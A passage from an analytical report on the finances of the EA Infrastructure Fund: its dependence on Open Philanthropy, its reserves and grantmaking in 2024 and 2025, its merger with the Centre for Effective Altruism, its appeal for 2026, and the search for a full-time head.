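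The proposed remedy was to concentrate on "principles-first" effective altruism, which meant supporting both research that compares causes and communities that do not favour one cause in advance. Several readers liked the plan, but one expected many donors to want to see a round or two of grants before giving. EA Funds planned to begin its trial of the new approach in the second quarter of 2024, after the match ended. EAIF was therefore asking for money when it had rejected its old strategy but had no results from the new one.

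The LTFF gave donors more information than EAIF did. In the summer of 2023 its managers had used a report on its past grants, EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), to advertise the match, disclose reserves of under $1 million and ask for at least $10 million over the coming year. Linch explained the LTFF's marginal grants before EAIF's, and admitted knowing EAIF less well and finding the reasoning behind its grants harder to generalise. The follow-up appeal quoted two LTFF managers on the good projects they could not afford to fund, but nobody from EAIF. Manifund's *Long Term Future Fund* shows that the LTFF also raised some money through a funding website.

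The two funds' causes probably also mattered. The LTFF could appeal to people worried about AI, and one of its managers noted in 2023 that many people outside effective altruism were starting to care about AI safety. EAIF was raising money to build the effective altruism movement, about a year after the collapse of FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's best-known donors. Linch and colleagues thought the movement's reputation had suffered, though less than many people supposed. No survey of donors shows how much this discouraged donations to EAIF compared with its unclear purpose or its lack of a permanent chair.

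## Where the money has come from since the match

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have given EAIF any new money for grants since the match ended in January 2024. Its earlier money lasted past that date, and EAIF still held about $2.3 million at the end of March 2024.

### Why a smaller fund had enough money

In 2024 EAIF made 40 grants worth $1.4 million, or about $117,000 a month, when its target the year before had been $800,000 a month. (The almost identical $1.39 million in its last payout report covers mid-June 2023 to March 2024, so the two periods share only three months.)

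Although EAIF had become much smaller, its managers said that more money would not have significantly changed their grantmaking. In a spring 2025 appeal, staff explained that whether a fund is short of money depends mainly on its reserves and the applications it receives. At the 2024 rate of spending, $2.3 million would last about 20 months without new donations. If the managers had funded every application above their bar, another million dollars would have gone unspent unless they lowered the bar. Staff added that this did not show how much money the movement could use, because they thought many promising projects had never applied.

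EAIF also had few people to look for such projects. According to Besceli's *Brief updates on EAIF*, Besceli worked on the fund for about 20 hours a week in 2024, while other fund managers worked about five hours each and mostly assessed applications. Besceli's main aim was to answer applicants on time, which EAIF had often failed to do. Besceli also found it hard to know what kind of work EAIF should focus on. Besceli thought a clearer vision would help donors decide whether to give, but put other work ahead of developing one.

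EAIF therefore had enough money in 2024 largely because it was spending so little.

### The shortage of 2025

By spring 2025 EAIF was making more grants and had begun to run short of money. Part of the increase came from outreach by its managers, who contacted promising applicants, wrote a forum post and ran a workshop at a conference, all in less than a week of full-time work. One result was an application from Ark Philanthropy, a start-up that advises very wealthy donors, which received $280,265.

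The other new source of applications was Open Philanthropy's withdrawal from some areas. EAIF staff wrote that established organisations were approaching the fund because they might otherwise struggle to find money. EAIF gave $393,510 to one of them, which asked to remain anonymous. The organisation had received thousands of applications for its programme and worked closely with hundreds of participants, some of whom later published papers on AI alignment at leading conferences.

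EAIF was no longer receiving grant money from Open Philanthropy, but it still depended on the foundation indirectly. Open Philanthropy's choices about other organisations affected who applied to EAIF, and so how much money EAIF needed. Replacing the foundation's money could end the four kinds of dependence that EAIF had in 2023, but it could not end this one. When Open Philanthropy paid for most of EAIF's grants, a cut to that funding would have reduced EAIF's income, whereas now a cut to another organisation could increase the demand on EAIF.

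The $393,510 grant was about eleven times EAIF's average grant in 2024 and made up 14 per cent of what the fund expected to give in 2025. Together with Ark's grant, it accounts for nearly half of the rise in annual grantmaking from $1.4 million to $2.8 million. A few large applicants can therefore leave a fund of this size short of money.

Open Philanthropy's withdrawal contributed to the shortage, but it is hard to say how much, and it may not have been the main cause. Staff did not publish the number of applicants affected, and noted that these organisations usually had at least one other funder. EAIF also continued to receive applications unrelated to Open Philanthropy or to EAIF's own outreach, and had raised its funding bar only slightly.

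The same grant is modest evidence that EAIF's managers were using their own judgement. If they had been following Open Philanthropy, they would have been less likely to spend so much in an area it was leaving. The managers may still have shared Open Philanthropy's opinion of the organisation, since a foundation can leave an area for reasons unrelated to the quality of the projects there.

### Joining CEA

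In April 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and EA Funds announced that they would merge. They expected Open Philanthropy to keep supporting operations by funding CEA, but not to resume funding EA Funds' grantmaking in the foreseeable future. They did not expect this support to come with restrictions on grantmaking, and hoped that other donors would cover a growing share of the costs.

Open Philanthropy continued to help with EA Funds' operating costs after it had stopped paying for EAIF's grants. It lists two grants for these costs, totalling $602,000, which followed its support in November 2022 and were mainly for the salaries of staff who handle operations and grant logistics.

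The reasons for merging were mostly practical. Effective Ventures was winding down, so EA Funds would otherwise have had to become an independent charity. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and EA Funds argued that raising money and making grants in several countries is very difficult, and that EA Funds was most likely to survive inside a larger organisation. CEA was already building the legal and financial systems it would need. It could also advertise the funds through its conferences and website, and hire full-time grantmakers and fundraisers, whereas the Infrastructure Fund had been relying on a few part-time managers.

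The merger also put more decisions in one organisation. CEA runs its own programmes for the movement, and EAIF may receive applications from projects that compete with them. The two organisations admitted that the merger could make it harder for such projects to get funding, and that they could not entirely rule out a bias towards CEA's interests. They promised to welcome criticism and other funders. That promise is a fairly weak safeguard for an applicant who needs money now, especially as few other funders support this kind of work.

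The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2026 showed another way a parent organisation can influence grants. A departing manager wrote that many of the grants the fund's managers had been most excited about were legally complex or could harm CEA's reputation, such as grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy. Over time, this manager had begun to consider only grants that CEA could easily handle. The manager thought CEA's caution was reasonable, and CEA was trying to improve the process. EAIF's grants are usually less contentious than the LTFF's, but it also funds individuals and small new projects.

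CEA itself relies heavily on Open Philanthropy, though it does not appear to publish the exact share. The best available evidence is the accounts of Effective Ventures' British charity, which housed CEA, EA Funds and several other projects. In the year to June 2025, the charity recorded £11.24 million in donations and grants, of which £7.08 million, or 63 per cent, came from Open Philanthropy, up from 47 per cent the year before.

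Those percentages probably understate how much the charity's own programmes relied on Open Philanthropy, because the totals include about £2.5 million for EA Funds and Giving What We Can to pass on to other projects. If none of that money came from Open Philanthropy, it provided about four-fifths of the charity's remaining donations and grants. This is only a guide to CEA's position, because the charity also housed the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for nine months of that year, and CEA also received money through Effective Ventures' American charity.

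The trustees of the British charity listed the loss of major donors among its risks and expected Open Philanthropy to give "ample warning" before ending support for a project. One of the three trustees, Eli Rose, worked at Open Philanthropy and had significant influence over some of its funding for the charity's projects. Claire Zabel, who had held a similar double role, had resigned in March 2024. The 2023 separation had ended such double roles for the fund's chairs but not for the charity's trustees.

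Open Philanthropy also helped pay for CEA to become independent of Effective Ventures. Its *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) reports a grant of $460,000 through the British charity, and Open Philanthropy lists a simultaneous grant of $990,000 through the American one. The move took longer than CEA had planned. In early 2026 CEA, which by then included EA Funds, was still part of Effective Ventures and aimed to leave by the middle of that year.

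### The appeal for 2026

EAIF next asked for money on 24 November 2025. It had made 34 grants worth $2.4 million since January, despite a two-month pause in grant processing that EA Funds had planned for the merger. The average grant was about $71,000, twice the previous year's average. Giving What We Can's list of the fund's recent grants includes $106,653 for Rethink Priorities to improve the movement's public image, and $52,500 to free a lecturer at the University of Miami to work on a textbook about effective altruism.

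Besceli reported a balance of $1.3 million and expected to grant another $0.4 million by the end of the year, which would leave $0.9 million. To repeat its 2025 total of $2.8 million in 2026, EAIF would have to raise $1.9 million. Without new donations, the $0.9 million would last less than four months at that rate.

Besceli based the $2.8 million on the previous year's spending rather than on an estimate of how many good projects would apply, so it was not strictly an estimate of EAIF's funding gap. Besceli also mentioned totals of $1 million and $4 million, and expected EAIF to divide the money among types of project in much the same way at either level. The amount EAIF had to raise depended heavily on which total it chose.

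| Grants in 2026 | Left over from 2025 | Amount to raise |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0 million | $0.9 million | $0.1 million |
| $2.8 million | $0.9 million | $1.9 million |
| $4.0 million | $0.9 million | $3.1 million |

Judging roughly from its balances and grants, EAIF received at most about $2.8 million after the match, between the end of March 2024 and November 2025, or about $140,000 a month. Its balance fell by about $1 million in that time, from $2.3 million to $1.3 million, and it granted at most $3.8 million, counting all of its 2024 grants and those it had made so far in 2025. Its income was probably lower than that, because it made some of its 2024 grants before April.

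By this estimate, the appeal asked donors for slightly more than they had been giving, since $1.9 million over a year is about $158,000 a month. But EAIF was spending about $233,000 a month in 2025 and had been drawing on its savings to cover the difference.

EA Funds does not appear to have published how much the appeal raised. Besceli had planned to publish a general update and a payout report within a few months, but the newest EAIF report that EA Funds lists is still the one that ends in March 2024. No total for EAIF's 2026 grants seems to be available. As of early December 2026, EA Funds does not appear to have made another public appeal for EAIF.

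Fundraising for EAIF does not seem to have been a high priority. In a review of its 2025 work, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) described EAIF as in "maintenance mode" until it had a full-time leader, and said that EA Funds had done little public fundraising. A redesign of the EA Funds website had reduced the share of visitors who left immediately from 46 to 38 per cent, but had not yet increased the share who donated.

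### The search for a head

Loic Watine became director of EA Funds in January 2026 and soon began looking for someone to lead EAIF full time. In *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, Watine left it to the new head to work out which projects the fund should support, how it should differ from other funders, and why donors should choose it. The new head would also have to find more donors. Until someone filled the post, EAIF was unlikely to have a new strategy or a serious fundraising campaign.

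CEA extended the first application deadline from 22 April to 3 May, then advertised the job again on effectivealtruism.org's *Opportunities Board* with a deadline of 11 August. One undated version of the advertisement, Centre for Effective Altruism's *Head of the EA Infrastructure Fund*, offered an American base salary of $143,123. Another version, still online in late November 2026, offered $203,433, or 42 per cent more, and invited applications on a rolling basis.

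CEA does not appear to have announced a hire. The repeated advertisements suggest that the earlier rounds did not produce one, although a jobs site can leave an old listing up after the post is filled. If the higher salary is the later one, CEA may have been trying to attract stronger candidates. But CEA also set pay outside the United States differently in the two advertisements, so the increase could have been part of a wider change.

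### Whether EAIF can find more donors

One argument against expecting much diversification is that Open Philanthropy provides most of the effective altruism movement's money, about 89 per cent in 2023 by one estimate. If organisations in the movement get nearly all their income from inside it, the average share they get from Open Philanthropy, weighted by budget, must also be about 89 per cent. A few small organisations can depend on Open Philanthropy much less without changing that average much. This is harder for organisations with budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, including EAIF at $2.8 million, and close to impossible for the largest.

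Critics reply that this argument counts too few donors. Many people who give to global health or animal welfare based on evidence do not think of themselves as part of the movement, and the estimate leaves most of them out. This is a good reply for a malaria charity but a much weaker one for EAIF, because people outside effective altruism have little reason to pay for the movement's local groups and podcasts. By a rough, unofficial count for about 2024, donors gave some $2 million a year through Giving What We Can's platform to effective altruism and effective giving combined. EAIF would have needed almost all of that to meet its 2026 target, and the category also includes Giving What We Can itself.

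The arithmetic limits the movement as a whole, but any one organisation can beat the average if others fall below it. EAIF's grantmaking budget already does, mainly because the fund lost its largest donor. In 2022 EAIF received about $10 million, including $1.6 million (16 per cent) from donors other than Open Philanthropy. By the estimate above, its income since the match has been no more than $1.7 million a year. Its other donors seem to be giving about as much as they did before the separation, though neither figure is precise.

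EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund is the best evidence that a fund can raise more money. In just over a year with a full-time leader, Karolina Sarek, its annual fundraising rose from roughly $3 million to $9.9 million, the Centre for Effective Altruism's figure for 2025. That was almost as much as the fund had raised in the previous three years combined. Sarek's team published a three-year strategy and began to seek out projects instead of waiting for applications. According to *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (2025), the fund planned to distribute at least $20 million and was $11.6 million short for 2026.

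Watine believes that full-time leadership gave the Animal Welfare Fund a clearer strategy, which in turn brought in more money, and hopes to repeat this at EAIF. The explanation is plausible, since EAIF has lacked both a full-time leader and a settled strategy. But the evidence comes from only one fund, which had other advantages. Giving What We Can recommends the Animal Welfare Fund but not EAIF. The fund can also appeal to people who care about farmed animals but have no interest in effective altruism. Even users of the movement's own forum, who should be EAIF's most sympathetic audience, put the Animal Welfare Fund first in their 2025 donation vote, and EAIF was not among the three winners. Only 314 people voted, so this is weak evidence.

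It is also unclear who gave the Animal Welfare Fund the extra $7 million. If most of it came from one or two wealthy people, the fund has grown without becoming much less dependent on a few donors. EAIF is smaller, so it could more easily end up in that position. A single gift of $1.9 million would have met its whole 2026 target and made the giver its dominant donor.

Staff at AI companies may become a large new source of money. The departing Long-Term Future Fund manager described strong interest among funders in how to spend the billions of dollars these employees are expected to give. But the manager was discussing AI safety and did not suggest that any of the money would go to EAIF. EA Funds' new fund for AI risks is a more obvious choice for these donors than EAIF.
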